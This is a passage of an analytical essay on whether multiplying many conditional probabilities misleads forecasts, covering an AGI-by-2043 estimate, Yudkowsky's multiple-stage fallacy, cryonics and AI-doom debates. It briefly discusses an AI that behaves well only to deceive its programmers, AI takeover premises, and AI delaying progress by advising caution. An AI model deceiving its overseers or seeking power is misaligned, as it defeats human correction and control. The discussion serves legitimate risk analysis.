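Ari Allyn-Feuer, then a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, then a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote for an essay contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as, roughly, AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI. They set human cost at $25 an hour and require such systems to be in large-scale use by 2043. A machine as intelligent as a person that cost $1,000 an hour to run would not count, and neither would self-driving vehicles that took over every driving job.

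They divide the route into ten steps and give each a probability on the assumption that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | By 2043 | Product so far | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| People invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | not needed |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | 75% |
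| People invent cheap, good robots and make enough of them | 60% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% | 95% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% | 95% |
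| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% | 98% |

Seven of the ten steps are more likely than not. Only the running cost looks very doubtful, and even without that step, the combined probability would be just 2.5%.

The percentages in the last column multiply to 41%. Most are higher than those for 2043 because by 2100 there would be time to train machines slowly, build the factories and recover from a war. The low figure for 2043 therefore comes mainly from the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI is likely in the long run.

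### How they reach 16% for running cost

The 16% combines a guess about how much calculation an AGI needs with a guess about how cheap calculation will become.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. She assumed that its 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, each fire about once a second, and counted each firing as one arithmetic operation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this estimate about a thousandfold because one research group needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single nerve cell. They raise it another hundredfold because a nerve cell could fire about 100 times a second and also computes when it doesn't fire. Their estimate for the brain is therefore between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second. Running that many operations would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour at 2023 prices.

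An AGI might need far less computing power than a brain, or more. The paper divides the possibilities into ten bands, from 10^16 operations a second or fewer to 10^25 or more, and gives each a 10% chance. It also estimates how much the price of computation will improve on 2023, giving a 2% chance of no improvement, 50% of a tenfold improvement, 40% of a hundredfold improvement, 6% of a thousandfold improvement and 2% of anything better.

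Ten bands and five price levels make 50 combinations. The paper multiplies the two percentages to get each combination's probability, then adds up the probabilities of those that cost less than $25 an hour. For example, an AGI in the lowest band on hardware ten times cheaper has a 10% × 50% = 5% chance and would cost $2.50 an hour or less. The lowest band contributes about 10 percentage points to the total, the next band about 5, and all the others together about 1. So nearly all the probability of an affordable AGI comes from cases where it needs a thousandth or less of the computation the paper attributes to a brain.

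The result is sensitive to where the threshold falls. By the paper's figures, an AGI in the second band on hardware ten times cheaper would cost exactly $25 an hour, as would several other combinations. The 16% estimate excludes all of these, and including them would raise it to about 25%.

### Alternative routes and conditional figures

The authors acknowledge that readers may distrust their method. "Any framework that multiplies ten probabilities together is almost fated to produce low odds," they write. They say the method would be unfair if it left out alternative routes to the goal, or if it estimated the probability of later steps without assuming that earlier ones had succeeded.

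They answer the first charge by saying that their steps are general enough to cover any kind of algorithm. The only technology they assume is the ordinary transistor. They put the chance of inventing a better device by about 2035 at 20%, the chance that it is more than ten times better at 5%, and the chance that manufacturers can then scale it up in time at 30%, for a combined chance of 0.3%. The need for robots is more debatable, since AI that worked only through computers might still transform an economy. They think it would not, partly because about 90% of workers earn less than $25 an hour and much of their work is physical. They invite readers who disagree to set the robot step to 100%, which raises the total to 0.67%.

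On the second charge, they say they did adjust for earlier successes. They assume a world close to transformative AGI would build power plants and chip factories much faster than people did in 2023. They also assume it would face more regulation, because workers would feel threatened, and a higher risk of war, because rival countries would too.

The adjustment looks incomplete in the step on chips and power. The authors treat seven levels of demand for wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips, as equally likely, from under 100,000 to over a billion. They give a 98% chance of meeting demand at each of the two lowest levels, 86% at a million wafers, 34% at ten million and 3% or less above that, for an average of 46%. But if running an AGI has already become cheap, each one needs fairly little hardware. They estimate that AGIs doing a tenth of the world's work would then run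 on 300,000 to 30 million wafers, so the highest levels of demand could come only from training. If training needed no more chips than running did, the three highest levels could mostly be excluded, and the average of the other four would be 79%.

### Objections to particular steps

One critic asked whether the 60% for algorithms implied a 40% chance that no algorithm of 2043 would produce AGI, however much computing power it had. Sanders answered that the 60% referred to algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. That makes the step clearer, but the next two steps are also about time and computing, so some of the same obstacles may lower the product twice.

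The 40% estimate for fast learning starts from the observation that people take 20 to 30 years to become skilled at complex work, mostly by practising one thing after another. The authors say an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés in sequence any faster than a human can. The critic replied that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once and pool what they learn, and that 10,000 copies would probably cut the time at least tenfold. Sanders agreed with most of this but expected slow feedback from the real world to remain a bottleneck, as it had been for self-driving cars, whose developers had to send out fleets to collect experience. He added that if AGI arrived in 2038, only about four years would remain for training. He was open to a higher figure, and doubling it to 80% would double the final estimate to 0.8%.

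The critic was most sceptical about the brain estimate. Machines had already matched people on a range of visual tasks, with millions of times less computing power than they should have needed if matching one nerve cell takes that much calculation. Sanders denied that the paper required AI to imitate nerve cells precisely, and the critic conceded that it allowed for AI much more efficient than a brain. How likely such efficiency is remains in dispute. Raising the combined chance of the two lowest bands from 20% to 50% would raise the 16% to about 37%.

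Another objection was that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a project succeeds if the total of five scores is above average, and each score has a 50% chance of being above its own average. The chance of success is then about half, whereas requiring all five scores to be above average would reduce it to 1 in 32. Sanders replied that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities. That method accounts for steps that influence one another, but not for steps that can replace one another. The paper's running-cost calculation does let efficient software compensate for expensive chips. Across the other steps, compensation would come mainly from early AI speeding up work on robots, chips and power.

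The paper doubts that possibility. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fed them, and computers helped engineers design better computers, yet growth stayed gradual both times. The paper also argues that research is limited by how much people will spend, not by a shortage of clever researchers. The historical cases are relevant but not decisive, because people still did the thinking in all of them.

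### How much time is left for a war?

The most serious objection to the last five steps is about timing. Each percentage should be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have succeeded by 2043, so the percentage for war should assume that the algorithms, robots and chips exist by then. According to the paper, if all this happens by 2043, it will probably happen in the last few years before the deadline. That would leave very little time for a war to derail anything.

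Their figure for war nevertheless covers almost the whole period. They estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because of Taiwan, where manufacturers make nearly all advanced chips, and a 75% chance that such a war would cause a decisive delay, which gives a 30% chance of derailment. If the risk of war were the same every year for 20 years, the chance of one in the final three years would be about 7%, and the chance of derailment would fall to between 5% and 6%. The probability of avoiding derailment by war would then be about 94%, not 70%.

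The paper partly anticipates this objection. One note says that derailments count only if they occur well before transformative AGI, and that anyone who expects it within five or ten years should cut these risks substantially. Another accepts that it may make more sense to estimate how likely chip production is to grow if no war happens, but leaves alternative orderings to the reader. Reordering the steps would fix much of the calculation. If the 46% for chips and power is conditional on peace, then multiplying it by the chance of peace is correct, and only the label is wrong. If it already allows for a war over Taiwan, the calculation counts the war twice.

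Even with no risk of derailment, the five technical steps give only a 1.1% chance of success. But because the probabilities are multiplied, raising several of them increases the result by a large factor. If a reader ignores derailment and raises the probability of fast learning to 80%, of low enough running costs to 37%, and of enough chips and power to 79%, the result is 8.4%, about 20 times the original estimate that included derailment. If robots are also unnecessary, it is 14%. The paper says that only an extreme set of assumptions gives more than 10%, but there is a fairly ordinary argument for each of these changes.

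### What would test the forecast

Several steps depend on quantities that people can measure long before 2043, and the 2023 paper is detailed enough to show what evidence would count for or against it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a dollar to buy 10 to 100 times as much calculation after about 15 years. That is growth of 17% to 36% a year, so by 2026 a dollar should buy roughly 1.6 to 2.5 times as much as in 2023. The price of AI work that matches an hour of a person's work, done to the same standard, would be a more informative test than the price of chips, because most of the 16% depends on AI needing much less calculation than a brain.

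The chip estimate starts from about two million of the most advanced wafers made worldwide each year, of which the chip designer Nvidia used perhaps 20,000 for AI. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had been growing by about 50% a year. The authors thought it aggressive to assume that this growth would continue until 2042, when it would require about 50 million wafers a year. Several years of faster growth would therefore be evidence against their 46% estimate. For electricity, they gave a 95% chance of building 10 gigawatts for AI if it needed that much, 67% for 100 gigawatts and 33% for 1,000. The whole United States generated about 500 gigawatts.

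A suitable robot could cost about $200,000 if it worked for 20,000 hours, or $10 an hour. In 2023 Boston Dynamics was selling a four-legged robot for $75,000, and Tesla hoped to sell a humanoid one for as little as $20,000. Production was further from the target than price. By the forecast's estimate, the world might need 40 million robots a year, and Boston Dynamics had sold only hundreds. Regulation is harder to assess. The forecast gives a 70% chance that regulation won't delay transformative AGI past 2043, so a new AI law matters to that estimate only if it could cause such a delay. A law requiring companies to publish safety reports might have no effect, while a long ban on training large systems could be enough.

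### Yudkowsky's textbook from the future

A low chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is little comfort to someone who fears that AI will kill everyone, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set aside disasters in which an AI does one exceptional thing, such as designing a lethal virus. The AI would need to do this only once, so neither its hourly cost nor the supply of robots would matter.

Yudkowsky's essay on MIRI's website is about dangers of this kind. He thinks people will probably soon build AIs far more intelligent than themselves, and that such an AI would probably wipe them out unless it cared about their welfare. He would count it as a success if a powerful AGI carried out some huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Unlike Yampolskiy's argument, his conclusion that developers are not on course to succeed therefore does not depend on demanding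 perfect safety.

Yudkowsky also says that none of this is impossible in principle. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

He compares the missing ideas to a change in the design of neural networks. Each unit in a network applies a simple function to its input. For decades most researchers used S-shaped functions called sigmoids, which pass training signals poorly through many layers. Later they adopted the ReLU, a simpler function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It works much better. Earlier researchers could have used it, but they didn't know how well it worked.

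If six months would be enough, as the comparison implies, then a safe design exists, and people have more or less the materials and machines to build it but lack the knowledge. In Hamlin's terms, aligned superintelligence is infeasible relative to what people know, not absolutely. Yudkowsky and Ellen can both oppose building AGI now, but on Yudkowsky's view a century of research could solve the problem, while on Ellen's no amount of research could.

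The textbook illustrates this view but gives little evidence for it. The history of the ReLU shows that researchers can overlook a simple improvement for decades, but it can't show that alignment has an equally simple solution.

### One try and a deadline

Yudkowsky thinks the problem would be solvable with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects people to have neither. The "first critical try" is his term for the first time anyone runs an AI capable enough that a misaligned one would kill everybody. Developers can learn from weaker systems before then, but nobody would survive to learn from a failure on that try. Competition limits the time, because he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He says either limit would be a terrible challenge on its own.

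An example with invented numbers shows how much retries matter. Suppose safety requires solutions to ten independent problems, and each attempt at a problem has an 80% chance of success. The chance of solving all ten is about 11% with one attempt at each, and about 92% with three. Yudkowsky gives no such figures, which fits his warnings about the multiple-stage fallacy.

He thinks practice on weaker systems would help less than one might hope, because some problems will not appear in them. His example is an AI that behaves well only to deceive its programmers. Lacking other information, he guesses that this problem would appear about midway through the sequence of such problems, so about half would appear later still. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and find solutions that still worked in much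 more capable systems.

Yudkowsky also rejects the idea of building only weak, safe AI, because somebody else would then build the dangerous kind. The first developers would have to use their AGI to do something drastic enough to stop everyone else. He illustrates the scale of the task with "burn all GPUs", meaning the chips that run AI, though he doesn't recommend it. This requirement depends on politics as much as on engineering. If governments could reliably stop other developers, nobody would need an AGI to do it, and people could spend longer working with weak systems. He answers that agreements among the powerful would only postpone the deadline unless both hardware and software stopped advancing everywhere.

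His case also depends on a fairly sharp boundary between AI too weak to be a serious threat and AI that leaves no survivors. If there is a wide range in between, where a misaligned system does great damage but people can stop it and study what went wrong, they may get several attempts at the hardest problems.

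## The view that multiplying many steps misleads

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities together will almost always give a low result. Seven years earlier, in March 2016, Yudkowsky had made this a general objection in a Facebook post on the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people can get a low probability for almost any outcome by splitting it into stages and multiplying their probabilities, so the result may only reflect how many stages they chose. He says he has never reasoned this way and recommends that nobody else does.

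Yudkowsky earlier called the mistake the "conjunction fallacy fallacy". The conjunction fallacy, which psychologists have studied in experiments, is rating a combination of events as likelier than one of those events alone. He worried that people who know about this fallacy will too readily accept an argument that multiplies many probabilities, because multiplying seems to be the way to avoid it.

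### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published a forecast called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". He argued that to win the Republican nomination for president, Donald Trump would have to survive the early free-for-all, heavier scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame at the convention. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%.

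By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74%. Trump won. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver wrote, "We basically got the Republican race wrong."

Yudkowsky argues that Silver's probabilities for the later stages were wrong even on Silver's own terms. Anyone who had watched Trump pass four hurdles would have learned that he was stronger than he had seemed, and would have put his chance of passing the fifth above 50%. Silver's 50% probably reflected how Trump looked in August 2015, when Silver expected him to fail much earlier. Yudkowsky does not say that a low overall forecast was unreasonable at that time, since Trump's success surprised many people.

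The total is very sensitive to such adjustments. If Silver had given Trump 76% at each stage, the result would have been about 20%.

But one failed forecast is weak evidence against a method. Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, and Yudkowsky picked this forecast when it had already started to go wrong. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* instead attributes the error to analysts' commitment to "The Party Decides", a theory that party insiders largely settle nominations. This commitment made it hard for them to accept what the polls showed. If that is right, Silver would have been too pessimistic even if he had estimated the probability directly instead of multiplying steps.

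The two explanations are fairly compatible. A mistaken theory about party insiders would lower the estimate at every stage, and multiplying the estimates would then count the same mistake six times.

### The three errors

Yudkowsky mainly objects that people multiply probabilities without properly conditioning each one on the success of the earlier stages. He adds that even forecasters who know to do this rarely adjust far enough, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds much less than seeing one.

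People also forget alternative routes. If an outcome can happen without some of the listed stages, the product gives only the chance of the listed route, and the forecaster has to add the rest:

P(outcome) = P(all stages happen) × P(outcome | all stages happen) + P(some stage fails) × P(outcome | some stage fails)

Suppose the listed route has a 10% chance of succeeding, which would guarantee the outcome, and the outcome still has a 5% chance if that route fails. The total probability is then 10% + 90% × 5%, or 14.5%. Yudkowsky did not think that leaving out other routes mattered much in Silver's case. It may have mattered a little, because Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the convention.

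Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that people prefer middling probabilities. The market's 74% for Trump's last two stages corresponds to roughly a 90% chance of getting the delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. Yudkowsky says both figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them, especially to readers who know that things people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time. But a forecaster who never goes above 80% can make anything look improbable by adding stages, and one who wants a low answer will be tempted to add them.

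Some readers objected that people are usually too confident rather than too timid. A single forecast can be both, because multiplying timid estimates for each stage gives a total close to zero, which is a very confident prediction.

### Twenty-four steps and a jar of jelly beans

A fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong, between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, shows how small the error at each stage can be. The pessimist supposes that two dozen things change as AI goes from weak enough to correct to strong enough to kill everyone. Engineers might foresee three-quarters of these changes, but some of their solutions would fail on the first critical try, and they would have no solutions for the changes they didn't foresee. The optimist asks whether this is the same mistake Yudkowsky warns about.

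In her example, somebody takes a claim whose correct probability is 90% and splits it into 24 smaller claims that must all be true. They treat the smaller claims as independent and give each one 95%, which makes the product 29%. To get back to 90%, each step would need about 99.6%, which means a 0.4% chance of failure instead of 5%. Few people have the evidence or the confidence to distinguish those two figures. The optimist takes this as a sign that the smaller claims were never independent and that splitting the claim this way was a poor choice.

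She compares the pessimist's argument with a proof that nobody can build an image generator. An image generator has to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, and which compositions and colours people enjoy. Nobody could solve all these problems separately at the first attempt, yet image generators exist. A single learning process picks up all of these patterns from examples, so success at drawing birds suggests that the system will also learn to draw hands.

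One reader replied that nobody got image generation right at the first attempt either. The early systems produced bizarre pictures, and developers improved them step by step because a bad picture does little harm. This reply seems right. Image generators are good evidence that a long list of problems may have one solution, but not that people would find it without any failures to learn from, as "AGI Ruin" says they would have to.

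Another reader of the dialogue offered a cleaner example. A jar contains jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue ones in a row is one-third, because if the first bean is blue, the whole jar is blue and each of the other 99 draws has a probability of 1. Multiplying one-third by itself 100 times would wrongly give about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

The example is extreme because one draw settles the whole question. In most projects, an early success settles only part of it, and it is hard to say how much.

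### How far one success should raise the next estimate

*Multiple stages of fallacy*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that multiplying many steps misleads mostly because people nearly always underestimate the conditional probabilities. It plays down the problem of alternative routes, which its author thinks other critics exaggerate. The author is about 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct.

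Part of the argument is that the same habits of thought affect how people judge several premises. The post uses a report by Joe Carlsmith that breaks the risk of an AI takeover into premises, including that people will have strong incentives to build AGI, that alignment will be hard, that people will deploy the systems in circumstances that lead the systems to seek power, and that the systems will succeed. Someone who thinks that progress tends to come in sudden jumps will probably find it more plausible both that alignment is hard and that an AI could take over. Someone who thinks that incentives usually overpower caution will expect people both to build AGI and to deploy it recklessly. People who expected alignment to be easy can assume, for the sake of argument, that it has turned out to be hard, but will find it much harder to give up the general outlook behind their expectation when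 they estimate the next premise.

The author tested whether people wrongly assume the stages are independent by looking at the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, each of whom had given a probability for every stage. Reviewers who gave high figures for one stage tended to give high figures for others, and the pattern passed a simple test of statistical significance. The author says this result deserves almost no trust, because the data needed some adjusting and the test treated the correlations as independent of one another, which they are not.

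Even if this result were solid, it would show only that reviewers differ in their general outlook, not that any of them had failed to condition properly. But those differences matter to someone who doesn't know which reviewer to believe, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose one expert gives each of five stages a 90% chance of success, another gives each 30%, and you think they are equally likely to be right. The chance of passing all five stages is 59% if the first expert is right and 0.2% if the second is, so the overall chance is the average of those two figures, about 30%. Averaging the experts' estimates for each stage first gives 60% per stage and about 8% for all five, which is too low.

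The chain rule gives the same 30% if you update after each success. The first stage has a 60% chance of success. If it succeeds, you should now think it 75% likely that the optimistic expert is right, which raises the second stage's chance to 75% as well. With further successes, the third stage's chance rises to 84%, the fourth's to 88% and the fifth's to 89%. A forecaster who gave these numbers without an explanation would seem to be growing careless, but they rise because each success is more evidence that the optimistic expert is right.

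The post makes a similar point with share trading. If you lose money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, you should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing on Thursday, even if your reasons for each trade were unrelated. You have learned that other people's judgement has been better than yours, even though you still have no better way of valuing Boeing.

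The author also gives a mathematical result about logical inductors. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time, so well that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. The result concerns a fast, simple procedure that prints one statement after another, none of which contradicts the reasoner's axioms. As the list grows, the probability the reasoner gives the next statement, supposing all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100%, even if the statements have no logical connection. So an ideal reasoner that supposes a source has been right every time so far eventually trusts it.

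This result concerns the long run, but most forecasts have only about six or ten stages. It doesn't establish whether the reasoner would be at 99% or still at 55% after six statements, so it supports the direction of the adjustment but not any particular size.

An earlier success should raise confidence in a later one only if both need the same ability. If a team of AI developers has noticed and fixed three problems, each after it occurred, the team has three successes. But as one LessWrong commenter points out, this record makes it less likely that the team will prevent a fourth problem before it occurs. A record of preventing problems in advance would be grounds for more confidence.

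### The case for multiplying anyway

The chain rule of probability is a theorem, so errors in a staged forecast come from using bad numbers or treating optional stages as necessary, not from the multiplication. Critics of Yudkowsky's label think it obscures this, because it lets people dismiss a forecast for having stages without finding a mistake in it.

Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, had a personal reason to complain, because Yudkowsky had called one of his calculations an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The calculation was about cryonics, which means freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had listed everything that would have to go right and found that the combined chance was low.

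In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) he answers the charges. His probabilities were conditional, as a footnote to the calculation had explained. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating him would be too expensive, because a world that had managed to scan his brain would almost certainly have cheap and powerful computers. He left out alternative routes because he thought they added almost nothing. He gave the main one, reviving the frozen body itself, less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic. He also denies being a motivated sceptic. He wanted cryonics to work, and he chose the probability at which he would sign up before building the model.

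He concedes that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that their moderate probabilities added up, unnoticed, to a 75% chance of failure. He later corrected this. He also agrees that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and then think as if one had seen them.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post took up this last difficulty. Kaufman's estimates gave only about a 3% chance that everything would go well until the body was safely in storage. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that would also make it more likely that somebody would develop the technology for revival. Kaufman's model had about 30 probabilities, and the commenter doubted that anyone could adjust each of them for all the earlier ones. His footnote therefore could not guarantee that his answer was right, though the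 error may have been small.

Kaufman thinks the method is generally good. Someone estimating a large, uncertain thing in one go has little to work with, and listing the steps helps counter the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. He points out that businesses use the method constantly. To predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, they estimate what share will get through each step, from the first page to the payment, which works much better than guessing the overall figure directly. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions down this way all the time.

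The website is the easiest case, however, because a business can calculate conditional probabilities directly by counting how many of the people who reached the third page went on to the fourth. Nobody has such counts for cryonics or for safe general-purpose AI. The recollection about the tournament is better evidence because the tournament's questions were about single events, but it is one person's memory and not a comparison of the two methods. *Multiple stages of fallacy* also reports finding no good evidence that staged forecasts come out too low in practice. Kaufman asked his readers for more examples on either side, which are needed to settle the question.

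Even critics of this form of argument can be tempted to use it, as a comment on that post shows. The commenter argues that a good forecaster might have a 90% chance of not underestimating the first probability, 80% for the second, and then 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%. These multiply to about 8%, so the commenter concludes that a six-stage forecast is almost certainly too low, and gives the 2043 forecast as an example. But this is itself a six-stage argument with invented, middling numbers, and it ignores the possibility that a high estimate at one stage cancels a low one at another.

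### Five ways to avoid a catastrophe

A more recent dispute concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance of such a catastrophe at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply.

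Bentham's Bulldog lists five things that could prevent the catastrophe and estimates each on the assumption that the ones above it have failed.

| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance of catastrophe left |
|---|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces AI that is safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 8.1% |
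| Alarming near misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He calls it insane that the world is running a 2.6% risk, and he thinks far more people should work on preventing it. But he rejects the book's near-certainty of doom because the argument for it has several disputed steps, and the doubts about each step add up.

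He had also heard of the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because each of his figures is conditional on the earlier protections having failed. He thinks his case differs from Silver's, in which Trump would very probably pass every stage if he passed the first few. He still thinks it far from guaranteed that everyone dies if an AI is misaligned and nobody has had a warning.

Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but he thinks it is not enough to say that one's figures are conditional. He objects in particular to a remark in the review about taking "the outside view" on each step, which means estimating from how uncertain such matters generally are instead of from the details. Someone might estimate humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence for a hundred years by going through the years one by one. She knows nothing in particular about 2093, so she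 gives humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving that year. If she does this for every year, she ends up with a 63% chance that everyone dies.

The example is strong because the result depends on the period to which the 99% applies. A 99% chance of avoiding doom in each decade leaves about a 10% chance of doom over the century, while the same chance for each month makes doom practically certain. A number chosen because it sounds modest can't measure a risk, since it sounds just as modest for a month as for a decade.

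Harms also finds that the reviewer uses the same evidence in two stages. The second stage relies on reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for behaviour people want, and on training it in many different situations. The third stage assumes that ordinary training has failed, yet the reviewer's reasons for optimism there include these same two methods. Harms suggests merging the stages, which would give a combined 91% by the reviewer's own figures.

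How serious the overlap is depends on what the second stage includes. Harms at first took it to mean reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of an AI's answers to guide its training. A commenter on Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, thought the reviewer used "RLHF" loosely for all the practical methods now in use, and Harms granted that he had probably read it too narrowly. But the broader reading makes the double counting worse, because if the second stage already includes every current method, the third has to rely on methods that nobody has invented yet.

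Harms objects most strongly to the fourth stage. He says a near miss can save the world only if the AI does something frightening and people notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes the reviewer's own remark that five steps at 80% each have only about a one in three chance of all happening, and concludes that 60% is far too high.

Harms is using the method he has just criticised. He gives the steps middling probabilities and does not adjust them for the success of earlier steps. A world that had united against a dangerous AI and beaten it would surely be more likely than usual to ban the next one. The 60% would be correct if each step had about a 90% chance given the earlier ones, which is optimistic but not absurd. Harms may only have meant to turn the reviewer's reasoning against him. His list does show that "people shut the AI down"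 involves many steps.

These objections would raise the chance of catastrophe from 2.6% to about 9% if the third stage fell from 70% to 40% because of double counting and the fourth fell to 33%. That is more than three times as high but still far from certain. Harms says that reasonable people should be uncertain about the future, though he thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5% if people do build superintelligence is overconfident or uninformed.

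Harms also points to risks that the 2.6% leaves out. A malicious person could use an obedient AI to kill everyone, a risk the reviewer separately puts at about 8%. One rogue system could do enormous damage even if most were safe, and people could gradually lose control as machines outcompete them. He adds that the first stage does not count against the book. The title is about what happens *if* anyone builds superintelligence, so a reader who expects a worldwide ban can still fully agree with it.

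### Why both sides can use the same form

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied steps to show that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and Bentham's Bulldog multiplied them to show that it probably won't kill everyone. Harms listed requirements to show that a rescue is unlikely, and the pessimist in the LessWrong dialogue did the same for safety as a whole. In each case, the outcome described as a list of requirements came out improbable.

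A commenter on Harms's reply thought logic prevents this. By De Morgan's laws, the opposite of "A and B and C" is "not A, or not B, or not C". So if doom needs many things to go wrong together, safety needs only one of them to go right, and the two outcomes cannot both be improbable. This is correct, but it doesn't show which outcome has the long list of requirements. Each way of avoiding doom may have requirements of its own, as the shutdown does in Harms's version, and there may be several ways to meet each one.

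The commenter's last point does provide a useful check. Suppose you list five requirements for catastrophe and five for safety, and give each an 80% chance. Multiplying then gives catastrophe and safety a 33% chance each. If one or the other has to happen, the two figures should add up to 100%, so about a third of the probability is missing. With ten requirements on each side, nearly 80% is missing. Anyone persuaded by a long list could therefore write the opposite list, estimate its probabilities in the same way, and check whether the two results add up to 100%.

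Estimates can also come out too high. Someone who wants an outcome to look likely can list many ways it might happen, slightly overestimate the chance of each and add them up. Twenty separate routes to disaster at 5% each add up to 100%, so disaster appears certain. Kaufman mentions a smaller inconsistency of this kind, in which a person gives a 50% chance to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China. The chance of some war must be above 50% unless war with either country would always mean war with both.

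The best way to describe the jelly bean draws is to ask what colour the jar is, because the answer settles all of them. Describing each of the 100 draws separately is just as accurate but spreads one uncertainty over a hundred lines. Similarly, a forecaster who suspects that several requirements depend on one underlying fact should estimate that fact first. For AI safety, one such fact might be whether good behaviour in weak systems carries over to powerful ones. If it does, many of the pessimist's 24 problems may disappear together, but if it doesn't, solving a few of them separately may be of little use.

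Harms would go further and keep only two stages. People might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and if they do build it, things might still be fine, for whatever reason. This removes the double counting between the reviewer's second and third stages. But nearly the whole dispute then depends on one probability that nobody has a track record of estimating, which is the problem Kaufman listed steps to avoid. Splitting is most useful where people can find separate evidence for the parts. The price of computing power makes a good separate stage because anyone can look it up each year. "Ordinary training works" and "better methods work" are poor candidates until somebody can say what evidence would bear on one and not the other.

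## Whether an infeasible component ends the project or only one design

When engineers can't make a component, they usually look for another way to do its job. If they find one, the failure rules out one design but not the project. People who see engineering this way give little weight to long lists of requirements, because most of the items may be necessary only for the design the list's author had in mind.

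Managers sometimes plan from the start for the possibility that an approach will fail. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes a definition of a "parallel strategy" in which teams pursue two or more approaches to a task at once and any one success is enough. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued for this strategy in the 1950s after studying US Air Force research, and concluded that the benefit of extra approaches falls off quickly after three or four.

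Alternative designs can make a project much more likely to be feasible. The earlier design with 20 independent components at 95% each had a 36% chance of being feasible. If there are k such designs with no components in common, the chance that at least one is feasible is 1 − 0.64^k. But designs for the same project usually share components. If ten of the 20 components appear in every design, the chance is 0.60 × (1 − 0.40^k), where 0.60 is the chance that all ten shared components are feasible.

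| Number of designs | No shared components | Ten shared components |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 59% | 50% |
| 4 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 99% | 60% |

If every design shares the same ten components, adding designs cannot raise the project's chance of success above 60%. Only those ten are necessary to the project. A list of necessary components is usually much shorter than the full list for one design, but it is much harder to write with confidence, because even designs nobody has thought of yet must need every component on it.

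### The plutonium gun

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, had two designs for a plutonium weapon. According to the US Department of Energy's history, the gun design seemed so simple and practical that the project at first gave the alternative, implosion, low priority. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that the gun design would not work with the plutonium the project's reactors produced, and the project's leaders stopped work on that design on 17 July.

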